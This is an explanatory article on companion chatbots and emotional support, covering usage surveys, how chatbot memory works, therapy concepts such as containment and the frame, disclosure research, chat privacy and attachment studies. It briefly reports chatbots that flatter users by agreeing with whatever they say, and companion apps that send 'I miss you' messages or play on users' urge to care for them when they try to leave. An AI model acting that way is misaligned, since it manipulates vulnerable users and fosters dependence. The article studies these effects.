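# Emotional support from companion chatbots: keeping it within bounds, and what happens when it stops

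## What does it mean to keep a chatbot's emotional support within bounds?

A companion chatbot is a large language model chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing emotional relationship. Some companies sell products for this purpose. Replika, launched in 2017, gives each user a virtual partner, and Character.AI hosts a large catalogue of characters to talk to. But many people confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT, which companies sell mainly for writing, search and office work. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an AI companion as any system that provides companionship, "regardless of its designer's intention". Anthropic, which makes the general assistant Claude, similarly counts a conversation as "affective" when emotional or psychological needs motivate it, whether the user wants advice, counselling, company or romantic roleplay.

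A chatbot's emotional support has few built-in limits, because the chatbot is available at any hour and can keep a conversation going without a scheduled end. "Bounded emotional engagement" is a descriptive phrase for support that has a planned way to end and limits on its duration, the chatbot's role and what the chatbot claims about itself. No validated scale measures it, so nobody can score a product on it. The idea draws mostly on psychotherapy, where clinicians have long had to work out how to let a patient raise a painful subject and then end the session.

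### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they used them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). In the same survey, one in five adults under 30 said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

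Some surveys report higher figures, mostly because pollsters asked broader questions. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classifies 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", but this includes people who had used a chatbot only for amusement. Within that group, 32% had discussed their feelings with a chatbot and 20% had turned to one when lonely. Those are roughly 9% and 5% of all US adult internet users, which is close to Pew's result.

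Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of that 33%, 68% had used a general assistant and 5% a purpose-built companion. Enock and Margetts (2026) report in *Large Language Models in the UK* that 31% of people who use language models weekly seek personal or emotional support from them at least occasionally. Their online panel was unusually familiar with the technology, with 93% having tried a language model, compared with 58% in an Ipsos poll for the BBC. Ipsos put weekly use at 35% of the public. Applying the 31% to that figure suggests that about 11% of UK adults are weekly users who seek such support, though this is a rough estimate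 because it combines two samples.

Estimates for young people are much further apart. Only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of those who did also had help elsewhere (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*). Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). In the United States, the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 and found that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (NPR, 2026) describes a 15-year-old who kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be all right in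 a chemistry test. That clearly fits the JED question, but he would probably not call it mental health support.

Company records count conversations or messages rather than people. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of a million Claude conversations sought personal guidance. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, which is more than 47 million messages a day.

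### How a language model keeps up a relationship

Imagine a man whose wife died two months ago. He has been using a general-purpose AI assistant to write letters to the bank and the pension office. One night, unable to sleep, he types that the house is too quiet. The reply is kind and asks what his wife was like. He knows he is writing to a program, but he writes again the next night, and then most nights for three weeks, often past one in the morning. He has no therapist, and he doesn't want to wake his daughter, who lives in another city.

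He is a heavier user than most. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab surveyed 404 regular users of companion apps, and only 15% logged on every day, as Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* describes. More than nine in ten said their sessions lasted under an hour. (A session is one continuous conversation, from the user's first message until the user leaves or the system stops.)

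The model behind the chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what text comes next. Chatting does not change the weights. Each time the man sends a message, the app gives the model the conversation so far, and the model generates a reply from that text. The most text it can process at once is its context window. If he and the chatbot exchange 3,000 words a night, they will produce 63,000 words in three weeks, about the length of a short novel. The largest context windows can hold more than that, so the model can still use what he wrote on the first night if he stays in one conversation. If he starts a new conversation each night, the window begins empty and includes nothing he said before about his wife.

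Persistent memory is information stored from earlier sessions that the chatbot can use in later ones. In one common design, the app has a model write short notes ("his wife, Ruth, died in March") and adds them to the context window when the next conversation starts. In another, the app searches old transcripts for passages related to the new message and adds them to the window. Either way, the model gets only some of what was said. It may get Ruth's name but not the argument the user had with her the week before she died, which is what he most wants to talk about.

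The chatbot's manner comes partly from persona instructions, which are text that the company or the user places before the conversation. On Replika, a user can choose the type of relationship and write a backstory, which serves as the partner's "memories". According to Scientific American, some apps give their companions families, or anxiety and depression. On general assistants, the instructions are often plainer. In the Elon University survey, 28% of companion users had told their chatbot how to treat them and 19% had given it a name. The bereaved man has asked his chatbot to stop using bullet points and just talk to him.

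Training also shapes a chatbot's manner. Kirk and colleagues use the term "relationship-seeking" for behaviour that invites a bond, including humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for this behaviour on a ten-point scale and found that the average score rose by almost one point a year. A product may therefore be warmer than it was two years earlier, even for a person who never changes its persona settings.

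Together these parts produce continuity, the user's sense that the same partner, with the same memory and manner, will be there next time. A company can change any part separately. If it replaces the weights but keeps the saved notes, the man's chatbot still has Ruth's name on file but writes about her in a different voice.

It is unclear how much memory alone contributes. In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned whether the model could access a participant's earlier chats, and access made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. But those chats lasted five to ten minutes, and the participants had not sought out the chatbot because of something that had happened to them, so the result may not carry over to someone in mourning.

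### Containment, holding and the frame

The idea of containment comes from the British psychoanalyst Wilfred Bion, chiefly from *Learning from Experience* and the paper "A Theory of Thinking", both published in 1962. Bion described an infant who fears it is dying and can only cry. The mother takes the fear in, bears it without panicking, makes some sense of it and responds so that the infant gets the feeling back in a form it can tolerate. Bion called the mother the container and the feeling the contained. If she cannot take the fear in, the infant is left with a worse one, which he called "nameless dread". He thought analysts do something similar to containing mothers for their patients.

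Bion reconstructed all this from work with adults, and it is hard to see what experiment could confirm his account of the infant. The everyday clinical sense needs less theory. Containment means receiving a person's distress and helping to make it bearable, so that it does not spill over unmanaged when the conversation ends. (In AI safety the word usually refers to confining an AI system, which is a different subject.)

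Donald Winnicott, a paediatrician and psychoanalyst, used "holding" to mean the dependable physical and emotional care that spares an infant from constantly having to react to shocks. His "good-enough" mother also fails the child, a little at a time, as the child becomes able to manage. A chatbot that answers instantly every night doesn't gradually let its user down in this way.

With adult patients, therapists provide holding largely through the frame: a fixed time, a fixed place, an agreed fee and a role that does not become friendship or romance. The analyst Marion Milner took the word from painting in 1952, because a frame separates what is inside it from ordinary life. José Bleger, an Argentine analyst, observed in 1967 that people tend to notice the frame only when it breaks. The frame also protects therapists by giving them a break from the patient. Winnicott remarked in 1949 that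 ending the hour is one way an analyst expresses hate for a patient. A chatbot doesn't need a break from the user, so nothing on its side pushes the conversation towards an end.

Trauma therapists have a closing step for sessions that end while the patient is still distressed. The most explicit version is in EMDR, a treatment Francine Shapiro devised in the late 1980s, in which the patient recalls a traumatic memory while making guided eye movements. If the memory is still distressing near the end of the session, the therapist stops going deeper and leads a calming exercise. The therapist then warns that thoughts or dreams about the memory may come up during the week, asks the patient to note them, and returns to the notes at the next session. In one common exercise, the patient imagines putting the memory in a strong box and shutting it until the next appointment. The box is a container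 in a different sense from Bion's, because the patient sets the feeling aside and nobody else has to take it in. Trials have mostly tested EMDR as a whole, so the closing step is based more on clinical custom than on evidence of its own.

### Three weeks of nights beside a weekly hour

| Feature | Weekly therapy hour | The bereaved man's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Assessment, then agreement on aims, fee and confidentiality | He accepted terms of service, to get help with letters |
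| Time | The same hour each week, usually 50 minutes | Any time, usually after midnight, for as long as he types |
| Place | A room he travels to and leaves | His bed |
| Role | Therapist, with no other relationship | Shifts with his messages and the persona instructions |
| Memory | The therapist's recollection and notes | Saved notes and whatever is in the context window |
| Between meetings | Six days of managing alone or with other people | No gap unless he makes one |
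| Close | The therapist watches the clock and winds down | He stops typing or falls asleep |
| Signs of danger | A duty to assess the risk and act on it | Automated detection and perhaps a helpline number |
| Absence | Notice of holidays, sometimes cover by a colleague | An error message |
| Final ending | Planned over several sessions | Nothing planned |

The right-hand column is at least as good on some lines. No therapist answers at one in the morning, and three weeks may be shorter than the wait for a first appointment. Most bereaved people also recover without therapy, so a weekly session may be the wrong comparison for this man. In a Scientific American interview, Rose Guingrich, a cognitive psychologist at Princeton, suggests asking what alternatives heavy users have and how accessible those are. His alternatives may be talking to a friend or lying awake. A friendship has no formal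 frame either, but a friend gets tired, has work in the morning and eventually suggests talking at the weekend.

A chatbot can imitate a good part of the clinical work in text. It can name what the man describes and restate it in calmer words. It can lead the exercise with the box, mention that it is late and, with persistent memory, return to the subject the following night. A follower of Bion would object that this copies only the last step, because the mother in Bion's account is first disturbed by the fear herself and then recovers from it. That objection may not matter much to a man who wants to sleep. The chatbot's limited information matters more, because a therapist can see that he has lost weight or smell that he has been drinking, while a text chatbot receives only what he chooses to type.

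Therapy also has some safeguards that better wording cannot give a chatbot. Consent in therapy means that someone has explained what the treatment can do, what feelings it may bring up and when confidentiality ends, and that the patient has agreed. The therapist can also decline the case. The man gave no such consent, and nobody assessed whether writing about Ruth every night was a good idea. The chatbot also lacks a therapist's professional duty. A licensed therapist answers to a regulator and can lose the right to practise. The company behind a chatbot may have legal obligations, but the chatbot itself holds no licence. A worried therapist can also ring a psychiatrist or the man's doctor, while a typical chatbot can do little more than display a number for him to ring himself.

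Contact between meetings matters too. Therapists do not usually write to patients to say they miss them. Claire Boine, a law researcher, told Scientific American that two minutes after she downloaded Replika, it sent her the message "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" Sending such messages is a design decision, and a company could decide against it. Developers could also build in fixed hours and a closing step.

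Some people get support from a chatbot and a clinician at the same time. The American Psychological Association's *Discussing AI use in therapy* advises clinicians on how to raise the subject of chatbot use with these patients.

### Three ways the support can stop

Withdrawal here means the removal or reduction of a chatbot's support, whoever causes it, not symptoms like those of a person coming off a drug. Users vary greatly in how much a withdrawal matters to them. Asked how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of the companion users in the Elon University survey said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. These users still had access, so their answers are predictions.

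On the shortest time scale, support stops when a session ends. The man stops typing at 1:40 a.m. He can return to the chatbot tomorrow, but he may have just spent an hour talking about the night in the hospital and now be alone with the memory. Trauma therapists developed their closing step for this situation.

An interruption in the middle of a session removes the choice of when to stop. The man is halfway through describing the hospital when the service fails, he reaches a usage limit, or a safety filter replaces the reply with a standard notice. Bion's infant is a fair analogy, because the man has put the worst of it into words and nothing comes back. In a Reddit forum for Character.AI users, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute saw negative posts rise sharply during outages (*5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*). The people who post during an outage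 are probably among the most attached, so the spikes don't show how an ordinary user feels.

On the longest time scale, the service or the persona ends. The company may close the app, as happened with the companion app Soulmate in 2023, or replace the model so that the familiar manner disappears. The man may also decide to stop. Knox and colleagues point out that a relationship with an AI companion has no natural endpoint, since the companion does not age, move away or die. Unless somebody plans an ending, the relationship will probably end because of a business decision or because the user gradually stops using the app.

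A remedy for one of these problems often won't help with another. A calming exercise at half past one might help the man sleep, but it would help him little on the day the company retires the model. Thirty days' notice of a shutdown gives him time to save what he has written about Ruth, but no one can give notice of a server failure.

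## Why do people confide in chatbots, and what lasts after the chat closes?

An outage that is a nuisance for someone drafting a letter to the bank is worse for someone who has just begun to describe a death. People often reach that point sooner with a chatbot than with another person.

The usual account of how people come to confide in each other is social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973. Strangers begin with safe facts. If that goes well, they cover more subjects (breadth) and more private ones (depth), weighing at each step what they might gain by saying more against what they might lose. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* explains that fear and distress belong to the deepest layer, so people normally reveal them late.

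Chatbot users often skip the early steps. Danisan (2026), in *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions*, reviews research in which users told chatbots about mental health problems, sexuality and personal failures early on, sometimes within a few conversations. The theory can accommodate this because it holds that how deeply people confide depends partly on the downsides, and several of the usual downsides are smaller with a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human-Chatbot Relationships*, which followed 28 users for 12 weeks, found that they talked about everyday matters as well as emotional ones.

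### Why confiding in a chatbot seems to cost less

Many people confide in chatbots mainly because they don't expect to be judged. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked nearly 1,900 adults to recall a recent emotional experience and rate a chatbot and a human stranger as possible listeners. On average, they expected the stranger to be more supportive but also more judgemental, and the difference in judgement was larger. About two-thirds said they would rather tell the chatbot. Those who preferred a person expected no more judgement from a person than from a chatbot.

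The fear of being judged may be exaggerated. Shi and colleagues then randomly assigned most of these people to a five-minute text chat with either a chatbot or another participant. Those who got a human listener came away thinking humans were much less judgemental than they had expected, which someone who always picks the chatbot never finds out.

People don't always disclose more when they fear judgement less. *Digital Confessions* (2024), an experiment with 286 people, found that participants feared judgement less with a chatbot but trusted a human more. By their own ratings, they disclosed equally intimate things to both. Only perceived anonymity had a direct effect on how intimate the disclosure was. Yet many chatbot users aren't anonymous, because they are logged in to an account with their name and payment card on it.

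A chatbot's availability also makes it easier to confide in, since the user doesn't have to wake anybody or use up a friend's patience. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. Several had friends they could have called. One said that friends get tired of someone who is always complaining, and another said that even with people who love you, "you still don't want to be a burden".

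Replies that seem understanding then encourage the user to go further. PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* describes an experiment in which a chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones. People readily answered the personal questions and, after opening up, found the chatbot more responsive to their needs. The wording of the replies only partly explains this impression. Shi and colleagues used a language model to score the chatbot's replies for empathy. The replies were equally empathetic whether or not the user had wanted a chatbot, but users who had wanted one perceived more empathy in them.

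People also tend to confide in someone who confides in them. A chatbot has no life of its own, but it can generate text that describes one. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had German students answer a series of questions and read a partner's answer after each one. Some partners were real students, and others were fictional students whose answers the researchers had generated with PaLM 2, an older Google model. When the questions were personal and participants believed every partner was human, they felt closer to the fictional students (4.48 versus 3.85 on a nine-step scale). The generated answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants whose partner disclosed more also disclosed more themselves.

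That last link was weak, with a correlation of 0.18, and it was based on only twelve sets of answers, all written in advance. When Kleinert and colleagues told participants that their partner was an AI, closeness still grew, but it ended up lower and the participants wrote less. Other experiments on reciprocal disclosure have had conflicting results. *You Go First*, with 86 participants, found no significant difference in its preliminary results between a chatbot that disclosed things about itself and one that did not. Reciprocity therefore seems the least necessary of the steps. For example, the bereaved man tells his assistant about Ruth even though it may never claim to have lost anyone.

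### Telling a chatbot compared with telling a person

In the best-known early comparison, an experiment published in 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner asked some participants to talk about how they felt about a concern, and others to describe their schedule for the day. They told some that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. A person typed every reply, because chatbots couldn't yet respond well enough to emotional disclosure, as Ho recounts in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. People felt better, more optimistic and better understood after talking about their feelings. At least immediately afterwards, the benefit was the same whether they believed their partner was a chatbot or a person. The experiment could not test the effect of replies written by a chatbot.

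Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 to test those. People who had asked for a chatbot and got one rated the conversation well above conversations with a human. People who had asked for a human and got a chatbot rated it about the same as a human on empathy and enjoyment, though they were slightly more satisfied. The human listeners were other paid participants told to be supportive, so we can learn little from the result about how a chatbot compares with a daughter or an old friend.

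*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than journaling or watching YouTube did, and about as much as a human stranger. The companion helped mainly because users felt heard. In another study the paper reviews, texting daily with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting daily with an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may account for some of the difference.

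### Drifting from practical tasks to emotional use

Most of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed started using chatbots for coursework, job tasks or planning, without seeking emotional support, and later found themselves asking about a relationship or venting after a bad day. One couldn't remember how it had begun and noticed only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" The researchers call this relational drift, a term from earlier work. The man who began with letters to the pension office drifted in the same way.

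Participants confided in chatbots in large part because care was hard to get. One had stopped therapy because of the cost. Another could not afford $200 a session, or even the reduced rate offered by an online therapy company. A third had moved to the United States and struggled to find a therapist at all. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the US in 2025. Most participants used the chatbot when no therapist or friend was available, and for worries that seemed too small or too shameful to tell anyone, rather than as a replacement for either. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found much the same in online discussions, where people described turning to chatbots when their existing support felt insufficient.

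These accounts come from people who were already regular users, and Vecchione and colleagues describe their sample as small and self-selected, so the accounts cannot show how often drift happens. Someone who once asked a chatbot about a row with their sister, found the answer useless and never did it again would not have qualified for the study.

### What talking does to a feeling

People share 80 to 95% of emotional episodes with someone, according to Rimé, Paez and colleagues in *The Social Sharing of Emotions in Interpersonal and in Collective Situations*. Most people believe that talking lightens the feeling, and researchers have tested this in two ways. In some studies, they measured how strong an emotion was at first, how much the person talked about it, and how strong it was when the person later recalled the event. People who had talked more did not recover more. In other studies,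 participants described a painful event at length, in some cases the most upsetting of their lives, while a control group talked about something unemotional. Talking about the event did not make the memory less painful. Yet those who had shared an emotion reported more benefit than the controls did, saying that talking had helped them put their thoughts in order and that the listener had comforted them.

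Psychological debriefing, in which a group describes a disaster in detail soon after living through it, shows the same split between feeling helped and recovering. Participants generally called it useful, but reviews of controlled trials found that it did not reduce trauma symptoms, and a few studies found that it made them worse. Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a conversation has helped someone recover, whether the listener is a person or a chatbot.

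Rimé and colleagues explain the split by distinguishing comfort from rethinking. A distressing event leaves a person anxious and helpless, and an attentive listener eases those feelings. The memory becomes less upsetting only when the person sees the event differently or gives up a goal that the event has made impossible. People seldom want to do either in the first days after the event, when they talk about it most.

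Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the myth of venting*, tested this idea directly. Participants watched a distressing film and then talked about it with someone close to them. The researchers told the listener to respond with empathy, to prompt the participant to rethink the film, to do both or to do neither. Two days later, the participants saw the film again. Only those whose listener had prompted rethinking had recovered emotionally. Empathy made people feel closer to the listener and less lonely, and gave them the impression that they felt better. Watching a film is milder than losing a wife, but the experiment is unusual because it checked how people felt again after a delay.

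Writing about a painful event has a different time course. In the 1980s the psychologist James Pennebaker developed expressive writing, in which people write about an upsetting experience for 15 or 20 minutes a day over several days. They don't worry about grammar and usually get no reply. *The Event-Specific Benefits of Writing About a Difficult Life Experience* notes that mood often drops straight afterwards. *Therapeutic Writing Interventions for Adults With Chronic Pain*, a systematic review, found that the distress sometimes lasted for days or weeks and that benefits typically appeared one to four months later. The benefits seemed to depend on whether the writer had made sense of the event as well as relived it.

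Even then, the benefits are modest. *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018) pooled 39 randomised trials with physically healthy adults. It found no significant long-term effect on depression, though effects were larger with more sessions and a more specific topic, as summarised in *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment*. A later meta-analysis of studies with long follow-ups (Guo, 2023) found a small, delayed benefit, according to Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress*.

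### How far this applies to chatbots

Confiding in a chatbot resembles both writing and talking, because the user writes and gets an answer. The few direct tests mostly measure mood soon afterwards. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study in which young adults vented either to a chatbot or in a journal. Among those who were fairly worked up, negative feelings fell more with the chatbot. *Emotional coregulation in close relationships with AI agents* (2026) also found better mood after conversations with two AI agents. So the drop in mood that follows expressive writing may be smaller or absent when the user gets a reply. However, Nils and Rimé's empathetic listeners also improved people's mood immediately, and that improvement did not amount to recovery.

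What a chatbot's replies encourage probably matters more than whether a chatbot wrote them. Shi and colleagues instructed their models to be supportive and empathetic throughout, and many products are warm and agreeable by default. After months of use, one participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study said the chatbot would tell them they were right whatever they said. Nils and Rimé's evidence suggests that such replies would bring closeness and a sense of relief without changing how people feel when they are next reminded of the event. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a sustained fall in distress after one session with a chatbot that helped people reframe their beliefs, the kind of reply that worked in the film experiment. But developers can't simply switch every chatbot to reframing. If Rimé and colleagues are right about timing, someone in the first week of mourning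 would resist it and might well be offended.

Some of what a human listener provides can't be given in text. Rimé and colleagues report that as a story becomes more intense, listeners talk less and touch or hug the speaker more. When the man reaches the worst part of the hospital story, a friend would probably stop talking and put an arm round him, but the app can only send more text.

### The unsettled feeling

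Three things can outlast the session: an unsettled feeling in the user, an expectation of resuming, and a stored record.

If confiding stirs up a memory without resolving it, the user may close the app more upset than when they opened it. One participant told Vecchione and colleagues that the chatbot's continued questions "really made me spiral worse", and that talking to a human therapist later sorted out what the chatbot had amplified. Another said the chatbot fed her habit of dissecting every conversation, and that she would otherwise have moved on sooner. Eight participants kept diaries, which recorded sessions of up to four hours.

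People in successful writing studies often feel worse for a while, so feeling worse isn't proof of harm. But those studies set how long each session lasts and how many days people write. The man typing about the hospital at 1:40 a.m. has no such limits and may not expect to feel bad the next morning. If he does, the easiest way to deal with the feeling is to open the chat again.

### The expectation of resuming

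Even a brief chat with a chatbot makes people more willing to choose one again. After participants had chatted for five minutes, Shi and colleagues asked them whom they would choose next time. Of those who had talked to a chatbot, 70.1% chose a chatbot, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The shift occurred even among people who had originally wanted a human.

In a separate trial, run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. (People could choose both.) Among those assigned impersonal topics, neither figure changed much. These are stated preferences, and Shi and colleagues did not track whether anyone talked less to friends or family.

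Many people do not come back often. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, analysed chat histories donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. Among the 63 people whose files had usable timestamps, the average number of sessions was 27.6 but the median was 2, so a small group of heavy users pulled up the average. Nguyen and colleagues also found that some users expected care from the chatbot and returned repeatedly for support.

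Users who return tend to expect the chatbot to know what they said before. Danisan interviewed 12 users of ChatGPT and Character.AI about times when it did not. They treated the loss of a trivial detail as a technical fault, but when the chatbot lost something that mattered to them, some felt unrecognised, and many worked to restore continuity themselves. If a new session has no record of Ruth, the man has to tell the chatbot again that she is dead.

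### The stored record

Chats remain on the company's servers, often for longer than users realise. In 2025 OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, but for several months it had to keep deleted consumer chats because a US federal court had ordered it to preserve them as evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times. Several of Vecchione and colleagues' participants preferred Claude because of Anthropic's privacy terms at the time. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would keep chats for up to five years if users let it train models on them, and for 30 days if they did not.

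Persistent memory lets a chatbot bring up an old conversation in a new one. In June the man might ask for help choosing his daughter's birthday present and get a reply that mentions Ruth. He might be glad of it, or he might not be ready. Deleting the original conversation may not prevent this. ChatGPT, for example, stores saved memories separately from chats, so the user has to delete both. If a company has already trained a model on the conversation, deleting the conversation does not remove its influence on the model's weights.

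The law also protects chat records less than it protects a therapist's notes. Vecchione and colleagues point out that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not cover these conversations and that a court can subpoena them. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for conversations with a licensed therapist, so federal courts generally cannot force the therapist or the patient to reveal what they said. No equivalent privilege covers conversations with a chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged this in a July 2025 interview and said he thought it should change.

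Friends don't reliably keep secrets either. Rimé and colleagues cite research in which listeners passed on about three-quarters of the emotional episodes people confided to them. In one study, 33 students visited a hospital morgue, and within ten days nearly 900 people had heard about it. But gossip can bring help. If the man told a neighbour how badly he was sleeping, his daughter might hear of it and ring. A transcript on a server is far more complete than anything the neighbour would repeat, but it is unlikely to reach anyone who would check on him.

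People who confide in a friend often regret it as soon as they see the reaction, but those who confide in a chatbot may regret it much later, when they learn who else can read what they wrote. In July 2025 journalists found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some of them about mental health. The users had shared the chats by link and ticked a box that made them discoverable, though apparently some did not understand what the box did. OpenAI withdrew the option soon afterwards. Such cases do not show how common regret is, and worry is a poor guide to it, because people can worry and still keep confiding. Vecchione and colleagues found that participants who knew more about data practices were not reliably more concerned or more careful. One had decided that if the company was going to use the data anyway, she might as well get some benefit from it.

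## Does repeated emotional use make people dependent?

Some people keep confiding in a chatbot despite worrying about who can read their chats. This may only mean that they find the chats worth the risk, though it can look like dependence. Emotional dependence here means relying on a chatbot for comfort in a way that persists or grows when the benefit does not, or that crowds out other support. The bereaved man relies on his assistant but is not dependent in this sense if he sleeps better after writing to it and still rings his daughter on Sundays. He would be dependent if he kept writing after the chats stopped helping, or if he stopped ringing her.

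### Four signs of attachment

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory from the 1950s onwards to explain why infants cling to particular caregivers and protest when they leave. Mary Ainsworth and others later extended it to adults. According to the theory, stress activates an inborn system that sends a person towards someone who seems protective. Psychologists recognise an attachment by four markers:

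- **Proximity maintenance:** the person tries to stay close to the attachment figure.
- **Separation distress:** the person feels sadness or longing when contact ends or is under threat.
- **Safe haven:** the person goes to the figure for comfort when upset.
- **Secure base:** the bond gives the person enough confidence to go off and do other things.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that companion users show all four. As evidence of proximity, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app every day, from a few minutes to hours. Some left it open while they worked. In a separate survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship on the list.

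In the same line of research, Replika users were asked to imagine losing various things. They expected to mourn their companion more than any other app, brand, game character or car, and only a beloved pet ranked higher. These are forecasts by people who had already chosen Replika and stayed with it, so they show that strong attachment exists but not how often a new user develops it.

De Freitas and his colleagues' experiments, part of the safe-haven evidence, found that companions eased loneliness. In one, people used a companion daily for a week. The sessions kept bringing relief, but it did not build up from one session to the next. Painkillers work in much the same way and can still be worth taking, but relief that is only short-lived gives people a reason to come back for more.

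Evidence that companions provide a secure base is the most limited. In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who received no app. In a US survey of teenagers, 18% had used companions to practise social interactions. De Freitas acknowledges that researchers have rarely compared such benefits with those of other kinds of support.

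De Freitas calls companions "hyper attachment" objects because they combine a pet's constant availability with a friend's ability to discuss a bad day. Companions may also appeal to people's urge to care for others, because many express needs of their own, and some apps exploit this urge when a user tries to leave. De Freitas predicts, but has not shown, that people who feel responsible for a companion will withdraw more from other people, even after researchers control for how much comfort they get from it.

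None of the four markers is a symptom. Most people are attached to somebody, and attachment theorists generally consider secure attachment healthy. To identify dependence, researchers must check whether the attachment grows while its benefits do not.

### An experiment that varied the warmth

Kirk and colleagues tested this by using a steering vector to control how strongly a chatbot invited a bond. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one detached reply. They used these pairs to train the steering vector, another list of numbers, so that adding it to the activations made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made detached replies more likely.

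The steered model continues from *h* + λ*v*, where *h* is the activations at the chosen layer, *v* is the vector, and the multiplier λ (lambda) sets the dose. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is at its most relationship-seeking, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The trial used five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1) on Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

The researchers steered the models rather than giving them written instructions, which would have been simpler, because users can talk a chatbot out of instructions. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner midway through a conversation, models following written instructions moved by around four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point.

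The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a dose, a type of topic (their own emotional lives or UK policy) and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats. Another 1,506 adults had one session and answered follow-up questions a month later.

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to a warm chatbot (λ above 0) or a cold one (λ below 0), to conversations about feelings or policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory. They did not randomise who talked for a month and who talked once, so differences between those two groups are weaker evidence of cause, even though both came from the same recruitment pool.

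### Liking falls while wanting grows

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have more of it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler can still want to play long after it has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same separation.

After each chat, people rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm chatbots and partly because they came to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm chatbots more helpful.

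The study measured wanting as separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Warm chatbots raised the average rating by 6 points. The sadness grew by about 2 points a week across all levels of warmth, and slightly faster at the warmer levels, while people's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. By the end, warm chatbots had also raised people's expectation of seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points. A single session with a warm chatbot had no such effect a month later.

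Sadness grew mostly in the fourth week, when the study was about to end. Participants were earning £12 an hour, and 93% agreed they had enjoyed taking part, so some may have been sad to lose a pleasant routine. But the study was ending for people with both warm and cold chatbots, so this sadness about losing the routine does not explain the difference between the two groups.

Appeal and attachment both peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of about +0.5 and were lower at +1, possibly because excessive displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put people off. By the researchers' scoring, the median model released in 2025 was as relationship-seeking as Llama at a dose of 0.28, more than halfway from Llama's normal manner to the peak. A company that wants users to become attached would therefore do better with ordinary friendliness than with extravagant affection.

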